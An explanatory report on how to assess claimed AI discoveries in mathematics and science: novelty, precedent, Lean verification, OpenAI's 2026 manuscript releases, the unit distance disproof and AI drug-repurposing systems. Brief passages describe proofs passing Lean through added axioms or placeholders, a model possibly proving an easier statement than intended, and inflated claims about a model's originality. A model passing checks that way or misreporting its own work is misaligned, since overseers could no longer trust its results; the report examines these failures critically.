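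A literature search can miss that an answer follows from known results if no paper states it. GPT-5.2 Pro produced a correct proof for Erdős Problem 281 that looked new. A reader then noticed that the answer follows from combining two much older theorems. The model's argument was different, so the proof was new, but mathematicians could have known the result for decades.

By August 2026, people were arguing about whether models had borrowed individual steps from earlier work, as well as whole solutions. OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of its model Astra, and at first claimed that there had been no progress on the main result for any of the problems for at least a decade. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

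One of these improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can be packed in spaces with very many dimensions. The proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, had published with a collaborator in 2016, and Miller accused OpenAI of plagiarism. The other showed that at least one group (a kind of algebraic structure) cannot be approximated in a certain way by simpler groups. Its key step combines ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

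Both theorems seem to be new, since nobody had the packing estimate or the group before, and combining two papers is a normal way to do research. But OpenAI was wrong about how much of the work was the model's own, and specialists who knew the earlier papers caught the error. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the model had put all ten arguments into Lean, which automatically checks whether a proof is valid. That check would not have revealed the error, because a valid proof can use somebody else's idea.

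### Ideas that only look new

A research idea that nobody has carried out is even harder to assess. There is no proof to examine, and a reader may call the idea novel simply because they have not seen it.

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Forty-nine of them wrote ideas on set topics, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated ideas on the same topics. Si and colleagues put all the ideas into a uniform style and gave them to 79 reviewers, who did not know which were the model's. On a scale from 1 to 10, the reviewers rated the model's ideas 5.64 for novelty on average and the researchers' ideas 4.84. However, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on a topic were distinct.

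In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, a 2025 follow-up, Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas. Each researcher spent over 100 hours and wrote a short paper, which other specialists reviewed blind. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas. The model's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

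For *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to search for earlier work that matched 50 machine-written research documents. The experts judged that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) paraphrased existing work or borrowed substantially from it. Plagiarism detection software did poorly on the same task, presumably because the documents described existing methods in different words.

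These studies tested models that are now several generations old, so they are weak evidence about what frontier models can do. They are better evidence about how reviewers judge ideas. Experts who only read the ideas rated the model's above their colleagues', but that advantage vanished after people spent weeks trying the ideas out. A high novelty score from readers is therefore no substitute for searching for earlier work or trying the idea out.

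### Discoveries made after the cutoff

A model may have seen a result that was published after its training cutoff. Companies usually give the cutoff only to the nearest month, and later rounds of training can add newer material. Findings also tend to circulate before they are formally published. *The Singularity Gate* gives the median delay between preprint and publication as about 21 months in mathematics and six months in physics. A model with web access may find a result however recently it appeared. People can also reveal a result in their prompts, as may have happened when a team of biologists gave Google's AI co-scientist their own related paper.

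If a model's score drops when an evaluator replaces familiar questions with new ones, the original questions may have leaked into its training data. GPT-4o scored 88.0% on a popular multiple-choice test but 73.4% on a version rebuilt to exclude questions it might have seen.

*The Singularity Gate* is a 2026 benchmark that tries to make use of models' training cutoffs by asking about discoveries that became public only afterward. Its motivating example is whether a machine that knew only the physics of 1911 could have come up with a first version of general relativity.

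The benchmark includes only findings with no public trace before the latest knowledge cutoff among its five models. Each model's cutoff was found by asking it about well-known events, such as elections and sports finals, week by week until it could no longer answer correctly. The search for earlier traces covered preprint servers, press releases and conference programmes as well as journals. One question, about a lower bound in quantum computing, was rejected because the result had appeared as a preprint three months before the latest cutoff.

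A finding also had to overturn a common belief in its field and be something that a model could in principle reason its way to. This left 104 questions from five broad areas. The models could run programs but not search the web. Other AI models compared each answer with the abstract of the published paper and gave it marks from 0 to 5 for reasoning (R) and for outcome (O). The score is

100 × (R × O) / 25.

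An answer that gets 2 for reasoning and 3 for outcome scores 24%, while a lucky guess that gets 5 for outcome and 0 for reasoning scores nothing. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average, 17.75%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the lowest, 13.67%. No answer got full marks.

The paper is hard to rely on. Its title page names no author or institution. The sections on how the makers prepared the questions and on what the results mean contain only notes about what to write, and the appendix for the judges' instructions contains only a placeholder. However, the averages for the five areas are consistent with the overall scores.

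The scores also depend heavily on the judges and their instructions. When the makers rewrote the instructions to give less credit for general competence, the average reasoning mark of Opus 4.7 on a trial set fell from 4.60 to 2.70. One judge, an older OpenAI model, ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first, while the other two ranked it last. The makers dropped one of those two from the main results because it favoured Claude models. They had good reason to do so and published both sets of scores, but the change moved GPT-5.5 from fifth place to second, so we should not draw conclusions from the ranking.

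A more basic problem is that a model which cannot predict such findings may still be able to make new ones, contrary to what is claimed. Predicting what somebody else will prove, without feedback, is a different task from trying many approaches to a problem and checking them. All five models did worst in mathematics, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 10.71%, yet that model solved the open problem Donald Knuth had been working on. The benchmark also has no human comparison, so we don't know how well a good scientist would do. It is some evidence that the models of spring 2026 were poor at anticipating surprising findings, but it can't show that they were unable to make discoveries.

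### What Lean checks and what it leaves open

Mathematicians have usually checked each other's proofs by reading them. This is slow, and few people are qualified to check any given proof. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, ten research problems already solved by the mathematicians who set them. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review, even though solutions existed for comparison.

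Lean removes much of this work. It treats a mathematical statement as a precise description of what would count as a proof, and a proof as an object that has to fit that description. Suppose we want to prove that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. The proof is a procedure that takes a pair of proofs, one of P and one of Q, and returns them in the opposite order. Lean checks that the first item returned is a proof of Q and the second is a proof of P, so it rejects the proof if someone forgets to swap them.

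A small program called the kernel does the final check of a proof. Mathematicians and language models usually write a proof as a series of higher-level commands, which other programs expand into tiny steps. Mistakes in those programs do no harm, because the kernel checks every step they produce. Nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof, and the kernel checks a proof thousands of lines long as thoroughly as a short one.

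A proof can pass Lean's kernel without establishing its result. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, a proof can depend on extra axioms or on shortcuts. An axiom is something Lean accepts without proof, so anyone who adds the desired conclusion as an axiom can prove it in one line. Lean also has a placeholder for unfinished steps. These problems are easy to find, because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and unfinished steps appear on that list too.

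Checking that the formal statement matches what people meant is much harder. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. The claim "there are two different natural numbers a and b with a − b = 0" is false in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean will accept a proof of it with a = 3 and b = 5. A research problem may involve dozens of definitions, and a mistake in any of them could make it trivial. Contradictory assumptions also make it trivial, because any statement can be proved from them.

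Tao recounted that Erdős had stated problem 124 in three papers and left out an important assumption in two of them. Without that assumption, the problem follows from a known result. Nobody noticed until the AI system Aristotle proved the easier version in Lean in late 2025. The proof was correct, but the harder problem Erdős had intended was still open.

A Lean proof can also differ from the paper it comes with. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different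 proofs. If so, the theorem is probably true, but Lean still has not checked the written proof.

An evaluator therefore needs to compare the original question, the formal statement and the written proof. This usually takes far less work than checking the proof by hand, because the statement and its definitions are much shorter. It helps if someone who did not write the proof writes the formal statement. This is becoming less common, since models increasingly translate proofs into Lean themselves. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* described that process in November 2026 as changing mathematics. A model that struggles to prove the intended statement could end up proving an easier one without anyone planning it. The same comparison matters for the Lean check of the Riemann proof.

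Most claims outside mathematics cannot be checked by software the way Lean checks proofs. A chemist has to run the reaction, and a proposed treatment has to go through trials.

### Whether the result matters

A result can be new and correct without being worth much. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and improve programs, on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, equalled it on 36, and fell short on the other eight.

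Gómez-Serrano said that an expert in the relevant area might have obtained any one of these results with a few months of work. Each result was therefore modest, though no single expert would have known all the areas well.

Specialists also misjudge the importance of results. They may undervalue a result because it is outside their own area or because they were annoyed by how a company announced it. These mistakes become clear slowly, as other researchers build on the result or ignore it. Until then, the best evidence that a result matters is that people had tried to get it before the model did.

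### OpenAI's release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI put 722 mathematical manuscripts online, most of them the work of an unreleased model. The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can contain a main result along with supporting arguments, consequences or alternative proofs. Press reports give different totals, mainly because they count different things. Some give 706 or 377 results, which are close to the manuscript and family counts and probably measure roughly the same things at a different date or by a slightly different rule.

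*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%, or about 234 full solutions and 100 partial ones. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. None of these figures is the number of problems solved.

About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, that is about 156. On 10 October Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

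The first errors came to light within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to the digest of Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reported OpenAI's claim that it had found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credited outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

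Nobody could have read all 722 manuscripts carefully in a day, so the fact that only three were withdrawn doesn't show that the rest are correct. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expected more errors to turn up. He also thought OpenAI should have released the results with Lean proofs first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). That would have been sensible, because readers could have concentrated on whether each statement was right and whether the result was new.

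News reports also disagree about whether an independent body has approved the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that an advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the group had not endorsed them. The second account fits better with OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which says only that the company drew on the group's advice about how to release its results.

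Outside review since then has been patchy. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the majority that have no Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his specialty, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had been formally verified. He warned that mathematicians would take time to accept the results.

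Some of the manuscripts are very hard to read, which makes errors harder to find. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University said a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. She also asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its answer described at least one high-profile result as a serious hallucination. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence against a proof, and a mathematician would still have to find the faulty step. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that some of the texts were AI slop. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile had a better impression of the papers he looked at and thought they cited other people's work better.

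If the strongest claims hold up, few people will dispute their importance. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of efficient approximation, and an answer to a question about operator algebras open since the 1940s. Leech and colleagues think at least three results are at the level of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They also note that the release covers 90 of the "top 500" open problems, but AI systems compiled that ranking, so it can't replace the judgement of people in each field.

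We don't need to settle every case to conclude that at least some of the results are very likely new and correct. Suppose we count only the 156 with a Lean proof. Even if half of those had a faulty statement or an unnoticed precedent, which is a deliberately harsh guess, 78 new and correct results would remain, though some might not interest anyone.

Other claims can't yet be checked this way. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of modern physics, has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI has left it to a committee of five physicists to decide what to do with the 1,147-page proof, and the committee wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. Until mathematicians outside the committee can read the proof, it shouldn't count as evidence either way.

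## Checking that a result connects separate fields

A new and correct result may still lie within one specialty. The model's solution to Erdős problem 728 resembled existing proofs of similar results, so it provides little evidence on Patel's question about connections between fields.

Fields have no official borders. A workable rule is to treat two bodies of research as separate if their specialists rarely cite each other and few people know both well. By this rule separateness comes in degrees, and so does the credit for crossing a border. It also helps to keep three kinds of connection apart:

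- A method transfer uses a tool from one field to solve a problem in another. Willard Libby took the physics of radioactive decay into archaeology when he invented radiocarbon dating.
- A literature link joins two published findings that nobody had read together, and that jointly suggest something neither paper mentions. Don Swanson's link between magnesium and migraine was of this kind.
- A shared theory gives two fields a common set of concepts, as James Clerk Maxwell's equations did for electricity, magnetism and light.

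Each kind of connection needs different evidence. Transferring a method from one field to another works if it solves the problem. A link between two fields' literatures is only a hypothesis until somebody tests it. A shared theory can take decades to judge, because its value depends on the later work it makes possible.

### Swanson's method

Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, searched systematically for links between separate groups of papers. Suppose one group shows that A affects B, and another shows that B affects C. If no paper discusses A and C together, a possible effect of A on C goes unnoticed, even though the evidence for it has been published. Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge".

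Swanson's first example, from 1986, was fish oil and Raynaud's disease, in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. Nutrition researchers had found that fish oil makes blood less viscous, platelets less likely to clump, and vessels less likely to constrict. Other researchers had found thick blood, clumping platelets and constricted vessels in people with Raynaud's. Here A is fish oil, B is the set of changes in the blood and vessels, and C is Raynaud's. The two groups of papers hardly ever cited each other. Swanson combined their findings and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

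This kind of inference can easily go wrong. The effect of A on B may be too small to matter, or B may be a by-product of the disease rather than a cause. In 1989 Ralph DiGiacomo and his colleagues reported a small double-blind trial that supported the hypothesis for one form of Raynaud's. The 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil. Among those whose Raynaud's did not come from another disease, cold no longer brought on an attack in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit.

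Swanson had to decide which diseases and which of the many possible Bs to pursue. He and Neil Smalheiser later wrote software that listed the terms two literatures had in common, but a person still had to pick the promising ones. A language model could in principle pick them, and could recognise B when the two literatures use different words for it.

### Gwern's explanation and the daydreaming loop

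The pseudonymous essayist Gwern took up Patel's puzzle in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025) and suggested that models lacked two things. The first was learning from experience. A model's internal numbers are normally fixed once training ends, so it can't build on its own earlier thoughts. Gwern compared this to amnesia that stops people from forming new memories, and knew of no one with that condition who had produced a major new idea.

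Chatbots also lack background thinking. People keep thinking about problems while they rest or do something else, and they may have an idea that has nothing to do with the task at hand. A chatbot works only when someone sends it a prompt, and only on that prompt.

Gwern proposed a "day-dreaming loop" that would supply both:

1. Sample two concepts at random from a store of facts.
2. Ask the model for a non-obvious link between them, such as an analogy, a problem they share or a hypothesis that someone could test.
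3. Ask a critic, which may be the same model with a different prompt, to score the link from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Put the links that score well back into the store, or train the model on them, and start again.

The loop relies on ideas being easier to judge than to invent, just as a pun is easier to laugh at than to make. Storing the results lets the loop build complicated ideas from simple pairs. Once it has combined A and B into a new idea, it can later combine that idea with C, so it never has to sample three things at once.

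Most pairs yield nothing useful, so the search is expensive. Gwern guessed, based on the human brain, that background search might cost up to 20 times as much as the direct work, and expected few users to pay that much for an occasional insight. But companies might pay it and use the ideas to train cheaper models.

### The arithmetic of false leads

The critic may be a bigger obstacle than the cost. Take a store of 100,000 concepts, which contains

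100,000 × 99,999 / 2 ≈ 5 billion pairs.

Suppose that one pair in a million leads to a valuable idea, and that the critic wrongly passes one worthless pair in a thousand. These rates are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. At these rates, about 5,000 pairs would be valuable. Even if the critic recognised all of them, it would also pass about 5 million worthless pairs, or 1,000 for each valuable one. If it missed half of the valuable pairs, it would pass 2,000 worthless pairs for each valuable one.

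If generating and scoring a link costs one cent, the whole search costs $50 million, which a large AI company could afford. But if an expert needs an hour to assess each candidate that passes the scoring, assessing the 5 million false ones would take 2,500 years of full-time work, at 2,000 hours a year.

In general, the number of false candidates per true one is roughly

f / (p × s),

where f is the share of worthless pairs that the critic passes, p is the share of pairs that are valuable, and s is the share of valuable pairs that the critic recognises. A second critic with the same error rate would cut the ratio from 1,000 to 1 if its mistakes had nothing to do with the first critic's. Two copies of one model will probably fall for many of the same bad ideas, so the real improvement would be much smaller.

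This helps explain why mathematics came first. Lean checks formal proofs with very little effort and keeps f close to zero, whereas laboratory experiments and clinical trials can test only a few candidates at a time.

Asking about one disease cuts the number of pairs from 5 billion to about 100,000 but doesn't change the ratio of false to true candidates. The ratio improves only if true candidates are more common where the search starts, for example because a literature review has already removed the hopeless candidates.

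Nobody seems to have published a convincing test of Gwern's complete loop, with random sampling across fields, storage of the results and independent checks on the output. Several systems use parts of it. FunSearch fed its best results back in, but people had given it a single problem and an exact way of scoring. In the two biomedical systems described below, language models generate and rank hypotheses, but a person chooses the disease first, so they test whether models can find a link when someone supplies one end of it.

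### The unit distance problem

The best-documented mathematical case concerns a question Erdős asked in 1946. If we mark n points on a flat sheet, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart?

Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and an ordinary square grid gives about 2n. Erdős improved on this by shrinking the grid. In a large grid with a spacing of 1, each point away from the edges has twelve others exactly 5 units away. Four lie along the grid lines, and eight lie at an angle because 3² + 4² = 5². If we shrink the grid until 5 units become 1, most points have twelve partners instead of four, and there are about 6n pairs. Longer distances with more of these coincidences do even better. The best choice gives about

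n^(1 + C / log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most experts believed him.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements contain at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The original proof did not give a value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton University soon showed that it can be 0.014. According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, this means roughly one percent more pairs each time the number of points doubles. This small gain accumulates without limit, which Erdős had thought impossible. The exact answer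 is still unknown, because the best upper limit, n^(4/3) from 1984, is much higher.

### How the proof joins geometry and number theory

The problem belongs to discrete geometry, the study of arrangements of points and shapes, but the solution comes from algebraic number theory, which studies how numbers factorise in systems larger than the ordinary integers.

Erdős's grid already uses a little of this theory. We can treat the point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These numbers are called Gaussian integers, and 5 is not prime among them because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). Combining such factors in different ways produces the extra points at the same distance, so a number with more factors gives more pairs.

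The model replaced the Gaussian integers with a sequence of larger and larger number systems. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, simplified the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Choose a number system in which each number corresponds to a point in f different planes at once. The system must have the property that a number with length 1 in one plane has length 1 in all of them.
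2. Choose an ordinary prime, such as 101, that splits into f pairs of factors. The number of ways to combine them grows exponentially with f, and many combinations lead to numbers of length exactly 1.
3. Collect the numbers inside a bounded region, allowing fractions with one fixed denominator. Two of them are one unit apart whenever they differ by one of the numbers from step 2.
4. Keep only one of the f planes. The pairs are still one unit apart, and no two points land in the same place.
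5. Repeat this with larger and larger values of f.

The number of points is at most a^f, and the number of pairs is at least half of b^f, where a and b stay fixed as f grows. If b is larger than a, the number of pairs grows at least as fast as the number of points raised to a power that approaches log b / log a, which is greater than 1. With the invented values a = 100 and b = 110, log b / log a is about 1.02.

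Keeping b above a is difficult because larger number systems tend to spread their numbers out more thinly. Number theorists have known since the 1960s about infinite sequences of systems, called class field towers, in which this thinning stays limited. In Alon and colleagues' example, the power exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10^−38, but any fixed excess is enough to refute the conjecture.

### How separate the two fields were

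Comments on the proof give some idea of the gap between combinatorial geometry and number theory. Noga Alon considered it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. But the number theorists Melanie Matchett Wood and Arul Shankar wrote that they had not heard of it before seeing the solution.

The two fields already had some connections. Alon and colleagues list earlier work that used class field towers to build error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions. Alon had also remarked that problems like this one have deep links to number theory. At least one person had tried to connect the two fields on this problem, when Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto briefly looked for a counterexample in number fields.

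Tsimerman used number systems of limited size. He had considered letting the size grow but found the idea "very scary" because it often doesn't work out and takes a lot of time. Sawin explained that people had little reason to persist because the natural way to extend Erdős's construction, fixing one larger number system and taking more and more points from it, gives exactly the bound that Erdős already had. Nothing in that calculation suggests that the choice of system matters. The model instead enlarged the system and kept the region it took points from the same size.

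According to Thomas Bloom, a person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, expect other number systems to help, and know enough class field theory to see that the required systems exist in order to find the proof. Each condition is plausible, but few people met all four.

### What mathematicians made of it

Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal. But he was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it. He could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he did not say this had happened. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea.

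Gowers suggested measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this proof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the grid to other number systems, and to let those systems grow while keeping the primes small. He thought the full list would be fairly short, since much of what the proof needs was already in the literature. He guessed that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010s proof of a related conjecture about distances would have needed a much longer list.

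Short hints can still be hard to think of. Tsimerman warned against calling a finished proof obvious. Similarly, Kevin Buzzard said in Philenews' *Η AI νίκησε τον Erdős* that the main ideas were in the literature but that combining them took real ingenuity. Wood believed the experts who wrote the companion paper would have found a counterexample if someone had brought them together to look for one, but she added that without the model's proof, nobody had a particular reason to do that.

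Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that OpenAI had invited these mathematicians to comment. Their praise therefore calls for some caution, but they also criticised the work. Wood complained that the model's paper did not cite closely related ideas. Bloom thought some geometers would be disappointed because the construction brings no powerful new geometric tools. An Ars Technica article reposted on SoylentNews likewise described the proof as a clever combination of existing ideas from several subfields, without any genuinely new technique.

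The result is therefore a strong method transfer. Tools from number theory solved a famous problem in geometry that people had not been able to solve with earlier links between the two fields. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that related techniques solved other important problems within days, and that people substantially improved the result itself within weeks.

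It gives geometers and number theorists no new concepts in common, so it is not a shared theory. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis could contain a deeper connection. In March 2026 Terence Tao told Patel that such a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new link between unconnected areas. The newsletter Understanding AI recalled his remark in November, when mathematicians had barely begun to work out how the proof works.

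The unit distance result also weakens Gwern's explanation. OpenAI's account mentions neither learning between attempts nor any background search, yet the model connected two fields that are usually far apart. According to Shankar, the record of its reasoning shows it going quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, then working methodically once it reached the crucial one. This is rather like the daydreaming loop with one concept held fixed. A model can evidently do that kind of search, at least while working on a problem someone has given it. Gwern may still be right that models don't look for connections when nobody has asked them anything.

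### Google's AI co-scientist and liver fibrosis

Google's AI co-scientist consists of several language-model agents that propose hypotheses, criticise and rank them, and revise the best. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University, used it to look for existing medicines that might treat liver fibrosis, scarring that can lead to cirrhosis. He asked it for three candidates and chose two more himself. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) reports that two of the system's three choices blocked fibrosis in live human liver cells, while neither of Peltz's did.

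Five drugs are too few for a fair comparison between Peltz and the system. If exactly two of the five work, and whether a drug works is unrelated to who chose it, the chance that both are among the system's three is 3/10. The two sides also chose different kinds of targets. Peltz's had a lot of published support, according to PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, and other researchers may already have exhausted the obvious leads. A better comparison would have included little-studied drugs picked without the system's help.

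The system's best suggestion was vorinostat, a cancer drug. DeepMind says the drug blocked 91% of a damage response that can drive scarring. According to the abstract of *AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, the 91% refers to changes in how cells package their DNA in response to a signalling protein called TGFβ. It does not mean that 91% of the scarring disappeared.

Peltz then checked how new the idea was. He found more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis, seven of which mentioned vorinostat. According to PsyPost, four of these had nothing to do with fibrosis and one only listed the drug in a table of data. The other two had studied vorinostat for liver fibrosis directly.

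This was not a literature link in Swanson's sense, because researchers had already connected A and C in those two papers. The system picked out a neglected idea from a huge literature, and the idea did well in the laboratory. That is valuable, but closer to a very good literature search than to a new connection. It could count as a modest method transfer from cancer medicine to liver disease, but the earlier researchers had made it first.

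Peltz told PsyPost that his team was testing whether vorinostat can reduce established fibrosis, and that he was talking to drug companies about trying it as a treatment. Success in patients would make the suggestion more useful but would not change how new it was.

### Robin and macular degeneration

Robin, a system from the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse, comes closer to Swanson's method. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (*Robin*, 2025) gave it the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease. A language model compared the proposals in pairs and ranked them. The top-ranked proposal was to help the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells at the back of the eye, clear away debris.

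Robin then reviewed about 400 more papers and suggested 30 existing drugs, which a model ranked in the same way. The researchers tested five of the top candidates, and one, Y-27632, helped the cells take up more material. Given the results, Robin proposed a further experiment on gene activity and a second round of drugs. The researchers tested ten of these drugs. Ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma, did better than Y-27632.

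In Swanson's form, the reasoning is that drugs like Y-27632 (A) help retinal cells clear debris (B), and poor clearing of debris (B) is common in macular degeneration (C). Ghareeb and colleagues traced the link between A and B to a single paper that Robin had found, which showed the effect in cells from human donors. They say nobody had used this reasoning to propose this class of drugs for the dry form of the disease.

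Robin's suggestion is therefore a literature link, but between closely related findings. Both come from research on the same layer of cells in the eye, and other scientists had already suggested the same class of drugs for the wet form of macular degeneration. The fields linked in the fish oil and Raynaud's disease case were much less closely related. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* lists a second successful compound, KL001, which biologists know from research on the body's daily clock. That field is further from eye research, though eye researchers have known for decades that these cells clear debris on a daily rhythm.

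The size of ripasudil's effect is uncertain. Robin's analysis found that the drug increased the cells' uptake 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Results in this kind of experiment can depend heavily on which cells the analyst chooses to count. The researchers also measured uptake of fluorescent beads instead of the retinal debris that Robin had recommended, because the debris was harder to get.

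Later work has somewhat strengthened the finding. In *Robin*, an update for the study's publication in *Nature* on 19 May 2026, Ghareeb (2026) reports further validation in pigment cells taken directly from human retinas. According to Nature Asia, any treatment would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. By comparison, Swanson's fish oil hypothesis reached a trial in patients within about three years.

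Robin ran on o4-mini and Claude 3.7, according to a Japanese summary from Nature Asia. Both models were well behind the frontier when the paper appeared, so Robin's results also understate what a newer system might find. Better models could read more papers and propose more distant links, but each link would still need an experiment, and Robin's researchers tested only 15 drugs in the two rounds.

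## Measuring how much people directed the work

Robin linked two findings about retinal cells, but people had specified the disease and carried out every experiment. A model can look much more independent in mathematics, because it can do nearly all of the work on a computer. Checking whether it did requires looking at what people contributed before, during and after the run.

### A form for judging human direction

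Human direction has seven parts. For each one, a judge can ask a question and look for a particular kind of evidence.

| Part | Question | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Who picked it, and did they have reason to think this model could solve it? | A dated list of everything the team tried |
| Supplying the approach | Did anyone suggest a method or a paper, or whether to look for a proof or a counterexample? | The full prompt and any attached files |
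| Steering | What did people tell the model once it had started? | The complete transcript |
| Building the harness | Did anyone write tools, scoring rules or training tasks for this particular problem? | The code and the training history |
| Selecting among attempts | How many attempts were there, and who threw out the bad ones? | A count of all runs, including the failures |
| Checking | Who found the errors, and did their corrections add any ideas? | Dated drafts |
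| Recognising that the result matters | Who noticed that the output was new and worth reporting? | The first message that points it out |

The judge then grades each part:

- 0: the system did it.
- 1: a person did it, but needed no knowledge of the subject.
- 2: it took a specialist.
- 3: a person supplied one of the main ideas behind the result.
- ?: nobody outside the project can tell.

"The subject" means the field of the result, so an engineer who builds a general-purpose harness for a model that later proves a theorem gets a 1. The judge should also record what each grade is based on, since a published transcript is much better evidence than a company's description of one.

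Adding up the grades would be a mistake. Someone who names a famous problem, types "keep going" and runs the finished proof through Lean gets the same total, 3, as someone who supplies only the key idea, despite contributing far less to the mathematics.

Ordinary training shouldn't count as directing the work, because it is like an education, and we don't credit a mathematician's theorems to her teachers. Training a model on close variants of one problem is much closer to giving it the approach, and so is writing an exact scoring rule for that problem, as people did for FunSearch.

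### What a short prompt can hide

Companies often stress that the person who prompted the model was not an expert. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, published in August 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, collects several such claims. In one, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Claude Mythos Preview to find security holes overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. METR warns that even when a prompt is generic, expertise can have gone into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the answer.

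People direct the work partly by choosing the problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a field has 1,000 open problems and a model can solve 20 of them. Someone who picks at random has a 2% chance of choosing one the model can solve. A specialist who knows which problems are most likely to be solvable might narrow the list to 40, of which the model can solve 15, raising the chance to 37.5%. Both people could type the same one-line prompt, but the specialist would be almost 19 times as likely to succeed.

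The wording of a prompt can also reveal part of the answer. Timothy Gowers listed the hints an expert would need to reconstruct the unit distance proof, and the first was to look for a counterexample. A prompt that begins "Find a counterexample to" therefore includes that hint, although it looks like a plain statement of the task.

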